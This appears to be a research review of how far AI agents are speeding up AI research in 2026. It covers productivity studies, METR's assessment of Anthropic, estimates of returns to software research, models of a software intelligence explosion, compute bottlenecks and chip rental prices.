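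OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents a day, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The median was near zero in February and about $150 in June, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. Willison's best guess is that use has risen steeply since late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

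Altogether, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But an agent that spends a day making no progress adds as much to this figure as one that spends it fixing a serious bug. OpenAI doesn't say how much faster its research has become, and it expects overall progress to speed up by less than these numbers. It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

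### Algorithms that AI systems have improved

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported an early case of AI contributing to algorithmic research. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models repeatedly propose changes to a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best on automatic tests. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training time by about 1%.

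Anthropic runs a similar small-scale test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Production code probably has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already tuned it for years.

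In both cases the system made existing calculations run faster and didn't change how the model learns. Anthropic's agents came closer to real research in April 2026, when they worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

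That last problem could be common in algorithmic research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that most past efficiency gains came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. Agents make the fastest progress when an experiment is small, cheap and easy to score, so they may be better at finding minor refinements than a major advance like the transformer. They could still help with large-scale work by finding faults and making each test cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced InnovationEval, a benchmark that tests whether frontier AI can automate AI research and development, and gave its short answer as "not yet".

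### Why faster coding does not speed up research equally

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is this part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If coding takes 40% of a research project and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it 1.67 times as fast. Similarly, AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster, but total training time barely changed because the routine took up only about 5% of it.

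Large gains require AI to speed up several steps. Suppose that choosing ideas takes 15% of a project, coding 40%, waiting for experiments 25% and reading results 20%. If coding becomes ten times faster and reading results three times faster, the project takes about 51% of its original time. Researchers then spend about half of that time waiting for experiments, and better coding agents do little to shorten the wait.

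The law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way, but they can start a second project while the first one runs, and they can take on work that used to be too expensive. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would almost certainly not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

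### How much faster researchers work

Measuring how AI affects a person's speed requires comparing the same kind of work with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools were far weaker then than in late 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result is still a reason to doubt self-reports.

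METR (2026) ran a new experiment with later tools, but the results were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so their time on any single task was hard to measure. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has no reliable figure for the speed-up.

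Most of the other evidence comes from surveys. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity gain from Claude. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

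A wider survey by METR (2026) gave a lower figure. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment.

Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers more than doubled their total output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. In one standard economic model, for example, research output rises with the amount of code to the power of 0.4 if coding makes up 40% of the work. Eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research.

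Kwa assumes that each line is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the same model gives only 1.7 times as much research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

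### From faster researchers to faster progress

More productive researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic thought that doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, these guesses imply:

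| Source | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4× as fast | If they are 2× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic | About 40× | 1.3× | 1.1× |

Nobody has directly measured how much algorithmic progress speeds up when AI makes researchers faster. If AI had only doubled researchers' speed, the effect on progress could easily be too small to distinguish from noise in benchmark scores.

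### Whether the pace has changed

There is good reason to doubt that AI assistance has visibly changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration came before agents could do much research and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Since the pace can almost double without AI doing the research, a more recent acceleration could also have another cause.

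After the release of Mythos Preview, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. The model's strong results were a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

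METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Capabilities Index. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

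From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which answers part of Todd's objection. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI assistance, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

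The result depends on which models are included. When METR added other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors in 2025, some of its rapid improvement was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models looked better than they were, and 1.4 is too low. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and performance on messier work may have improved less.

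Scores on Epoch AI's public index allow a rough check. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a gain of 20 points. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year since the 2024 acceleration, counting forward from GPT-4's score of 122 in March 2023. This suggests that progress across the frontier sped up by about a third, but the margin of error is wide, since the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone spans seven points.

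In one recent case, an outside evaluator gave a higher figure for the speed-up from AI than the developer did. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Developers have reasons to understate AI's role as well as to overstate it, because a high figure can oblige them to take extra precautions.

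METR's estimate deserves more weight than staff surveys or counts of code because it starts from how fast the models improved. But it is still a judgement about one company, Anthropic, based on data that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, which is the figure the AI Futures Project uses for AI's own contribution. The same share of the 1.4-fold estimate would be 1.3-fold. By Redwood Research's conversion, a 1.7-fold gain would require researchers to work about 3.6 times as fast, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in March, while a 1.3-fold gain would require them to work less than twice as fast. By late 2026, AI assistance had therefore probably begun to speed up progress at Anthropic, by roughly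 1.3 to 1.7 times, though a one-time jump would fit the data as well as compounding gains.

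## When algorithmic self-improvement would keep accelerating

A one-time jump and compounding gains look alike at first. After a one-time jump, progress runs faster for a while and then slows, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Gains keep compounding only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the next improvement being harder to find. If that continued with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, it would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone.

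### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do all algorithmic research and run on a fixed set of chips. When they halve the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. This larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they take three months and 4.5 months even with the added researchers, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and later doublings come even faster. Growth is steady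 if the number of papers required exactly doubles each time.

The returns to software research, written r, are the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research input, which is all the research done so far:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r

To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the total grows by this factor every time, each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so twice as many AI researchers share the work. Therefore

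length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The doublings get shorter if r is above 1, which makes the exponent negative, and longer if r is below 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes four months. The formula then gives, in months:

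| r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All further doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 14.4 | 82.2 | No limit |
| 1 | 4.0 | 40.0 | No limit |
| 1.07 | 2.7 | 32.9 | 90.2 |
| 1.26 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| 1.89 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

At r = 1.26, a published estimate for computer vision, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the total time for all later and earlier doublings together approaches 4 ÷ (1 − 0.867), or about 30 months, however many there are. At r = 0.83, an estimate for computer chess, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about 14 months.

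Taken literally, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the 30 months and infinite efficiency at the end, which no real system can reach. It assumes that r stays constant however good the software gets, but there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so r must eventually fall towards zero. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to train a model or run an experiment. By the thirtieth doubling, the AI systems would have about two days to find the improvement, test it and put it to use. The formula therefore breaks down at 30 months, and a forecast has to include what would slow the process before then.

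The table also shows that crossing the threshold makes only a modest difference in the short run. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 33 months at r = 1.07 and 40 months at r = 1. During the first year or two, an observer could easily mistake one case for the other.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers don't have to wait for automated research to estimate r, because the same diminishing returns affect research by people. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates,

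r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a measure of research input. The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision.

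| Source | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains, with adjustments | None given | 1–4 |

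Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and that estimate has its own problems. Ho and Whitfill point out that papers on language processing leave out ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which help to train very deep networks, came to language models from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume steady progress.

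They also measured research input using OpenAI's staff and compute spending after November 2022. On a logarithmic scale, staff grew by 0.85 a year and compute spending by 1.3. With a weight of about two thirds on compute, research input grew by about 1.15 a year, while efficiency grew by 1.1. That gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate based on papers. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth in research input and raise r.

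Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress makes r uncertain too. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If staff growth is the right measure of growth in research input, an efficiency gain of 1.6-fold a year implies an r of about 0.55, a gain of 2.7-fold implies 1.2, and a gain of sixfold implies 2.1. Published estimates for language models include all three rates of efficiency gain.

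Most of these studies also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run the model. Training and running efficiency may have improved at similar rates, but nobody has good data on this for frontier models.

### If AI could do all of the research

Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up a great deal once AI systems can do every task in AI research and development, even if r is low. In early 2025, the compute that trained a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might need so much computation per task that these copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, but later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed. As a rough guess, the doubling time of software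 efficiency might fall from six months to one or two.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r. Eth and Davidson get their range of 1 to 4 by making two adjustments to the results of studies of separate domains. First, they might raise r by up to a factor of two because improvements after training, and methods that make models think faster, multiply the gains from better training. Second, they might raise it by another factor of two to account for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the evidence would point to values only slightly above 1.

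They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past research took place while compute was growing quickly and an explosion would have to happen without that growth. This range is centered on 1 on a logarithmic scale, so their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends heavily on how much weight one gives the adjustments and the objections about compute.

They also show that software could improve quickly even while progress is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which is several times the recent yearly gain from algorithms.

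Davidson and Houlden estimate how large an explosion might be. Their estimate depends on r, on how much full automation initially speeds up research, and on how far software can improve on fixed hardware before it reaches its limits. They let r fall as software approaches those limits, so efficiency never becomes infinite. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

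At the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, three years of progress is about ten and a half doublings of effective compute. These fit into one year if r is 1.26 and the first doubling takes about two months, or if r is exactly 1 and every doubling takes five weeks. Whether three years of progress fits into one therefore depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on whether r is above 1. Ten years of progress is about 35 doublings, which would require the acceleration to last much longer.

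### If people still do part of the research

By late 2026, AI had not fully automated any of the work in Anthropic's index, so a model that starts from full automation skips the stage research has reached. Tadepalli models that stage with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI. As AI improves, it can do a larger share of the tasks (capability) and more work per unit of compute (efficiency).

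The tasks are complements, so a great deal of progress on one task makes up only partly for a lack of progress on another. This puts two ceilings on total research:

research ≤ human researchers + AI work, counted in human-researcher equivalents

research ≤ human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and zero means not at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, the lower formula gives a ceiling of about six times what people could achieve alone, even with unlimited AI. If AI can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. With σ at zero, the ceilings would be two and ten times, as in Amdahl's law.

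If AI efficiency keeps doubling but the share of tasks AI can do barely changes, research is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, research is limited by the size of the AI workforce, which can't grow because a fixed amount of compute has to cover all of AI's tasks. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion therefore requires both limits to more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Otherwise, the slower-rising limit eventually holds progress back.

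Tadepalli divides his 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, which is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by staff growth of 0.86 to get 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

He can't measure capability directly because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Instead he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has three steps:

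- The time horizon has grown by 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to software rather than compute.
- He estimates how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
- He divides the resulting growth in capability by staff growth and by 1 − σ, which gives 3.45.

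The central estimate for capability, 3.45, is thus well above the threshold, but the evidence for it is thin. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that people completed under test conditions, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours. The estimate falls to about 1.4 if Tadepalli instead fits the spread to all tasks over one hour, or if σ is zero. With both changes, it falls to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

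Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Other reasonable ranges would change it, and Tadepalli himself rejects reading it as the probability of an explosion. When a central estimate is close to the threshold and the range around it is wide, about half of the draws will fall on either side, whatever the true value is.

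The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold assumed in his price data, the efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to 0.98, just below the threshold.

The model also leaves out things that could matter more than any of its inputs. It omits the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker, and it never reaches full automation, which could make an explosion look less likely. Its inputs come from years when compute was growing, and not all from the same years.

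The efficiency condition is usually the harder one to meet, since efficiency is the lower of the two figures in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Better data on what it costs developers to run models at a fixed level of performance would therefore help more than better data on how many research tasks AI can do.

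*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether algorithmic self-improvement already sustains itself. In the paper's model, better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement directly, by making the remaining ideas harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that does better research. Progress accelerates on its own if these two effects together raise the pace of improvement by more than 1% for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

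They estimate that algorithmic self-improvement would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though this figure is only as reliable as those reports. The index has typically risen 15 points a year. Compounded over that rise, 9% per point makes research about 3.6 times as productive, while 15% makes it about eight times as productive. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining when they wrote in September 2026, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

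### Whether experiments would hold research back

All these calculations assume that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research, at least on the tasks AI can do. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the workforce doubles ten times on a fixed set of chips, there are about a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute for their experiments.

Economists often describe such cases with a formula of this kind:

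research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If both start at 1 and labour then grows without limit, the labour term disappears and research rises by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also by Davidson, uses this argument to state the objection. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold at ρ = −0.2 and about sixfold at ρ = −0.4. Progress would then slow again as ideas got harder to find.

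A limit of 30-fold would still allow enormous changes within a year, so the objection is decisive only if compute and labour are strong complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over that period. If labs respond to this by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

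On Whitfill and Wu's simplest measure, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. Anything above 1% means compute and labour are substitutes, so limited compute would not prevent an explosion. But frontier models have grown, and so have the experiments needed to improve them. When Whitfill and Wu count how many near-frontier-size experiments a lab can run, the figure is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers would make progress at an accelerating rate. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

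Neither figure is strong evidence. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024, although Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments.

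The assumption especially weakens the lower estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, so we can't learn from the data how labs would respond if it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but helps less because compute stays fixed. If compute accounts for two thirds of the value of research inputs, only a third of r counts towards an explosion. The estimate of 1.26 for computer vision becomes 0.42, and the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. At 0.63, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last. An explosion would require an r above 3, which only the most optimistic estimates reach.

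Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on such models. Both inputs then grow together, and a fixed stock of chips is much less of a bottleneck.

This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they need experiments near the frontier. Developers use the same efficiency gains to make frontier models more capable, so a frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which favours Eth and Davidson. But it was predicting how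 a known method would scale, which is probably easier than judging whether a new method will work.

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by checking the code for bugs, choosing the most informative test and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, which need less compute. But each of these methods gives a limited gain unless the savings keep growing along with the workforce.

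Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either input halting research, which gives some reason to doubt that compute and labour are strong complements in general. This is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because those grew along with the supply of compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, which would test the question far more directly than any of these estimates.

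### Training time

Developers take months to train a frontier model. If AI researchers become more productive only when a new model replaces the old one, they can't improve faster than developers can train new models. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, however large each improvement is, progress can become infinite in finite time only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

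In the example with r at 1.26, the sixth doubling takes just under two months. If every doubling required a new two-month training run, the sixth and later doublings would take two months each, and efficiency would grow at a steady 64-fold a year. The first ten doublings would take about 25 months instead of 23. Training time would therefore end the acceleration, but progress would still be far faster than it is today.

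Developers could also shorten the runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make a run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Developers would have good reason to do this during rapid progress, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished. Improvements to prompts, tools and fine-tuning don't need a full training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But shorter runs use up part of each efficiency gain, so the gains left for better models would be smaller than expected from r.

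### Whether past gains depended on growing compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that most past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs. If so, published values of r may include gains that came from larger runs rather than from research. Those gains would be missing in an explosion because compute would stay roughly fixed.

From a review of published work, Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains came from compute-dependent advances, some of which are easy to miss in small experiments. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, had little visible benefit in the small models of 2019 and became important only as models grew.

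Davidson objected that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that even the "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. This reply also weakens Josephson's own case somewhat, since a developer whose compute stopped growing would still have those chips. DeepSeek trained V3, which performed strongly, in 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta used 31 million on faster chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek relied mainly on methods that work best at large scale, but it didn't need the largest stock of chips to use them.

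Davidson (2026) answered the argument about r on 26 November in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He accepts that scale-dependence makes r look higher than it is, but argues that the size of the error depends on how developers measure progress. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To find the gain at constant compute, the company should test the 2026 algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

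The error is modest because compute has only tripled between the two models. A yearly comparison also removes most of the effect that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found. The 2025 and 2026 models are both transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over older designs cancels out, leaving only the scale-dependence of that year's discoveries. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress roughly this way, over months rather than decades, and concludes that scale-dependence probably would not slow an explosion significantly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such algorithms can support a plausible case for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

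One weakness of Davidson's reply is that even a modest correction matters when r is close to 1. Reducing the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold removes about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale, and the same proportional correction would lower an r of 1.26 to about 0.96. His numbers are invented, so this calculation doesn't measure the true size of the correction, but it shows that a "small" effect could determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

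The other weakness is that most published estimates of r don't come from companies' yearly comparisons. The usual estimate of efficiency growth for language models covers 2012 to 2023, when training compute grew by many orders of magnitude and the field switched to transformers. The reply therefore supports companies' unpublished measurements more than the values in the table above. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate r at constant compute.

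## How each route helps or hinders the others

Each route affects the others. Developers keep buying chips while they improve their algorithms, although the argument about r holds the stock of chips fixed to isolate the effect of better software. Larger budgets push up the price of chips but also pay for chip research. Better algorithms can make customers want more compute in total, and AI systems have begun to help engineers design chips.

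### When more spending mostly raises prices

For a developer that rents chips, FLOP per dollar depends on demand from other companies as well as on how good the chips are. If all developers together triple their spending in a year when the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the average price of computation must rise by a factor of 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, even if the newest chips cost less to make per FLOP.

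How much of the extra money turns into compute depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, and technology stays the same, then

increase in compute = (increase in spending)^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

increase in price = (increase in spending)^(1 ÷ (1 + ε))

where each increase is a factor, such as 3 for a tripling. With an elasticity of 5, tripling the spending buys 2.5 times as much compute at 1.2 times the price. With an elasticity of 0.2, it buys 1.2 times as much compute at 2.5 times the price.

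In the short run, the supply of AI chips probably responds little to price. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that it costs about $6 billion to build enough factory capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year. If each gigawatt earns AI companies $100 billion a year, the first year's chips would earn that amount five times over five years, the second year's four times, and so on, for a total of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 times, or $1.5 trillion. With returns this high, one would expect companies to rush to build factories.

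His guest, Dylan Patel, replied that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and earlier in 2026 it did not expect to need mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030. It has since accepted that target, which Patel thinks is still too low.

If all developers raise their compute budgets at once, much of the increase goes to chip owners through higher rents until new supply arrives. The higher rents don't reduce the world's total computing power, because the chips keep running. A single developer can still get more compute by outbidding others.

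### Chip rents in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in autumn 2025 most market observers expected rents for AI chips to keep falling steeply. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the middle half of contract prices rising from $1.50–2.05 per chip-hour in January to $2.10–2.70 in April, and lists chips without a long contract as sold out from February. One-year contracts for the H100 cost 40% more than at their low in October 2025.

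Rents kept rising through the summer and autumn. By late July, spot prices were more than 40% above their February low. Ornn, a data firm that tracks completed rental deals, had the B200 at $6.38 an hour in early September. By 20 October it was at $8.77, a figure that the investor Tunguz quotes in *How Large is the AI Circle?*

Prices on Ornn's index then began to fall. The Chinese news agency Cailianshe gives its late-November figures in a report that SpaceX资讯 (2026) republished as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peak prices below follow from the reported falls:

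| Chip | Peak | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | About $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | About $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

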